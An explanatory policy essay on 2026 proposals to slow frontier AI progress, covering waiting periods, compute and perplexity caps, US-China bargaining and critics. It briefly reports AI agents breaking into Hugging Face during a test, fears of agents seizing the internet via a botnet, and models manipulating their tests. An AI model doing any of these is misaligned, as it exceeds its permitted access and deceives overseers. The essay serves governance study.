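Capability thresholds and compute ceilings both set a level that no model may exceed. In 2026 several leaders of AI companies began asking for limits on how quickly models improve. Such a limit requires a way to measure that speed, and it tends to keep whoever is ahead in the lead.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Fortune, 2026). Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist all signed.

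The signatories asked the US government to back work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their main concern was automated research. In the letter, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they warn that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research and that nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress. They leave the choice of a measure and a limit to later work. That probably helped the letter attract so many competitors, since people who disagree about whether to slow down can still agree that it should be possible.

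### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow down now. AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and the Hugging Face attack showed that developers did not fully control their agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the risk. He had considered earlier calls for a pause pointless because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones.

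His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside experts, called embedded evaluators, the same access as an employee so they could check whether the company kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with China and other authoritarian states.

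The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the later steps in more detail. American companies would need an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products. Agreements with China could range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement as the step just short of a full pause, and cites SALT as a model. He gives no unit for this speed and concedes that developers might get around limits on inputs such as compute.

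SALT is a poor precedent for limiting AI improvement, because it capped launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads. The New Indian Express says a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. It compares this to the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them.

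In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for an American law. Three concern oversight: risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The other two would slow development directly. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. It would also set capability thresholds and could block a company from training or deploying a model beyond them unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers these thresholds to compute caps but suggests no values for them.

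| Proposal | What it would limit | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, July | Nothing yet | To be developed | None |
| Amodei, September | Rate of AI progress | Not specified | None |
| Amodei, November | Use of a new model to build its successors | Days | 60 to 90 |
| Amodei, November | Models whose abilities outrun their safeguards | Tests chosen by an agency | None |
| Pachocki, November | Models beyond an agreed level of intelligence | Perplexity and other measures | None |

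The waiting period is the only proposal here with a numerical limit. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every six months and uses each one to build the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch the cycle to eight or nine months and reduce the number of generations per year by a quarter to a third. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would reduce the number by about 7 percent. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

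The wait would matter much more if AI could build its own successors quickly. Even if a model needed only a day to build a better one, a 60-day wait would limit the company to about six generations a year. Unlike a compute ceiling, a fixed wait does not become less restrictive as methods improve. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

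But the rule does not limit how much better each generation is. It also depends on the meaning of "much more capable", and a developer could try to avoid the wait through a series of small upgrades. The SALT II definition of a new missile led to a similar dispute over weight. For AI, the parties would have to compare abilities, which are harder to measure than weight. They would also need inspectors inside the company, since outsiders cannot see which model its researchers are using.

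### What a growth cap leaves free

An agreement could instead limit how fast training compute grows. If the largest permitted training run may grow by a factor of c each year while methods improve by a factor of g, effective compute grows by

c × g

each year. With c = 1, training compute does not grow at all, but at g = 3 effective compute still triples every year. The next table assumes that training compute would grow fourfold a year without a cap. The percentages compare growth on a logarithmic scale.

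| Cap on training compute | Growth in effective compute at g = 3 | Share of uncapped pace | Growth in effective compute at g = 16 | Share of uncapped pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 12-fold | 100% | 64-fold | 100% |
| Doubling each year | 6-fold | 72% | 32-fold | 83% |
| No growth | 3-fold | 44% | 16-fold | 67% |

The faster methods improve, the less a growth cap achieves. To let effective compute only double each year, the parties would have to set c at 2/g. The largest permitted run would then have to shrink by a third every year at g = 3, and to an eighth of its size every year at g = 16. A strict pace limit stated in compute therefore has to fall each year, and setting it requires the same uncertain estimate of g.

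A pace limit stated in perplexity would not require that estimate. OpenAI has published this measure, as the average loss on a collection of its own code, for 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

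Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began producing important results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further major new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At the recent rate, a developer would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. If an agreement held everyone to the earlier rate, the same progress would take 2.7 years.

No other company's figures are directly comparable with these. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute and a smaller part to automation, so a sudden drop in loss does not prove that AI is improving itself. Even if loss falls at a constant rate, abilities could grow faster and faster as it nears its floor.

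### Why the follower resists

A limit that slows everyone equally means the trailing country takes longer to reach the leader's current level. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. If both countries halved their pace, the gap in ability would stay the same, but Chinese developers would need fourteen months to reach today's American level. They could not catch up while the limit lasted. Japan objected to its naval ratio for much the same reason.

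The starting point of a growth cap also matters. Suppose one developer's largest training run is five times as large as another's. If each may double its own record every year, and both do, the ratio stays at five to one. If both instead share a ceiling that starts at the leader's record and doubles every year, a follower whose runs grow fourfold a year will catch up in about 2.3 years. A shared ceiling is therefore easier for the follower to accept and harder for the leader.

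The leader worries more about slowing down alone. If it is m months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its former pace while the follower continues as before, the follower catches up after

m / (1 − s) months

If the leader halves its pace and the follower does not slow down, a seven-month lead disappears in fourteen months. If the follower also slows down, the leader stays ahead and gives up only the benefits of faster progress. The leader's loss therefore depends almost entirely on whether the follower complies.

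Companies also risk losing ground to rivals if they slow down. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a game in which both players would do better if they cooperated, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other chooses.

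That comparison may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a rival's restraint is always worth exploiting. The New Indian Express summarises a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the outcome depends on four things: the gap in ability, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is anything to win. If both sides fear losing control enough, both pause. In another case, both would rather pause but don't trust each other, and inspections could help a great deal. In the case that most resembles Amodei's fears, the leader pauses and the follower uses the time to catch up. The model suggests that the follower stops doing this when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but that restricting its chips is not enough.

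ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a different reason for thinking that the leader could slow down without losing its lead. The catch-up formula above assumes that the follower's pace does not depend on the leader's, but Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models. American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that distillation closes about half of that gap. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down somewhat too.

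The article concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without a Chinese agreement and still keep its lead. This is plausible for a modest slowdown, but the estimate of what Chinese companies gain is based on little evidence, and the benefit disappears once they reach the frontier. ChinaTalk also considers having American companies wait longer to release finished models, which might preserve the whole lead because Chinese companies would have only older models to learn from. Delaying releases would not slow progress inside the American laboratories. It also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened during an internal test.

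### A threat, or a shared set of brakes

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to slow China's AI development, and to offer not to if China agrees to limits on the pace of development. The United States could slow it by tightening export controls on chips or by cutting off Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. China would then have to choose between an agreed limit and a slowdown that applied only to itself.

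The threat can only work if the United States would relax the pressure once China agreed. But Amodei wants to keep the chip controls during talks with China, and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him as wanting democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". If the controls stayed in place anyway, China would gain little by signing. China can also retaliate, because American weapons manufacturers need its rare earths and American data centres use many Chinese components. Lifting the controls would help Chinese companies catch up, so the United States would have to give up part of its lead to get the deal.

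Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes leaving the normal speed of development alone and agreeing in advance on when to brake. Wagman, a former head of Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks both governments fear some of the same catastrophes even though they agree on little else. They could draw up a list of warning signs, including:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that models do by themselves
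- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- methods that make it much harder for people to see what models are doing

If these signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified work before anyone reached it. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice.

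This is easier to accept than a permanent speed limit, because it restricts nothing until a warning sign appears. Until then, countries can still overtake one another. But Wagman gives no level for any of the signs, and some levels would be hard to set. Claude, Anthropic's model, already writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems. That share has little room left to rise, even if the amount of research done without people is still growing quickly. A warning level based on computing power could also miss a danger, because better methods can bring a dangerous ability closer without any unusual increase in chips.

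The two countries would also have to report the signs honestly just when doing so would stop their own most advanced work. Wagman acknowledges that neither the United States nor China would be convinced by the other's evaluators. Even at home, Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, companies have admitted evaluators but have not given them everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. They would probably show a foreign inspector much less.

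### What governments have agreed to

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US government announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could help each government find out quickly whether an attack by AI agents was deliberate, but it does not limit what either country may build.

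The governments planned another exchange by November, when Donald Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. Just before Trump left for Asia, his administration issued a rule against overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. In *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, GZERO Media predicted that the rule and a scandal over chip sales to China would overshadow the meeting. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, describes American policy as a choice between bargaining over these controls and enforcing them strictly, with something in between as the likely result. Goldstein and Salib's proposal can work only if the controls are open to bargaining.

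In the United States, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Accord is voluntary, and its provisions concern how companies supervise their work. The same day, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* that Trump had ruled out holding the industry back.

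### The case against pacing

The Trump administration's main argument is that the United States must not come second. The New Indian Express quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". If they are right, even a small chance of being overtaken outweighs most benefits of slowing down. But the argument depends on the winner being able to control what it builds, which Amodei doubts. The argument also makes an agreement harder to reach, because a government that believes the winner takes everything will expect its rival to cheat.

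Chinese commentators suspect that pacing is designed to keep China behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and protect an American monopoly. Amodei's support for chip controls makes this charge hard to dismiss, though it does not show that his safety concerns are insincere.

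Critics in the United States are similarly suspicious of Anthropic itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. He does not think the industry should police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could stop it.

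Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough, and his proposed law would apply only to frontier companies. A small company would be exempt at first, but the law would apply as soon as it began to compete seriously with the leaders, and any limit on growth from that point would help keep it behind them.

Others think pacing is too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough*, Representative Greg Casar argues for a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have written a bill to create one. Pacing only delays dangerous abilities, so it reduces the risk only if researchers use the extra time well. Amodei's waiting period gives them two or three months with each model, and nobody knows whether that is enough.

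The public is more receptive to slowing AI than the administration is. In an October poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that when people call for pacing, "no one knows what that means", which lets supporters promise benefits it might not bring and opponents attack things nobody has proposed. He expects the government to try pacing anyway, perhaps after another serious incident, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one by then.
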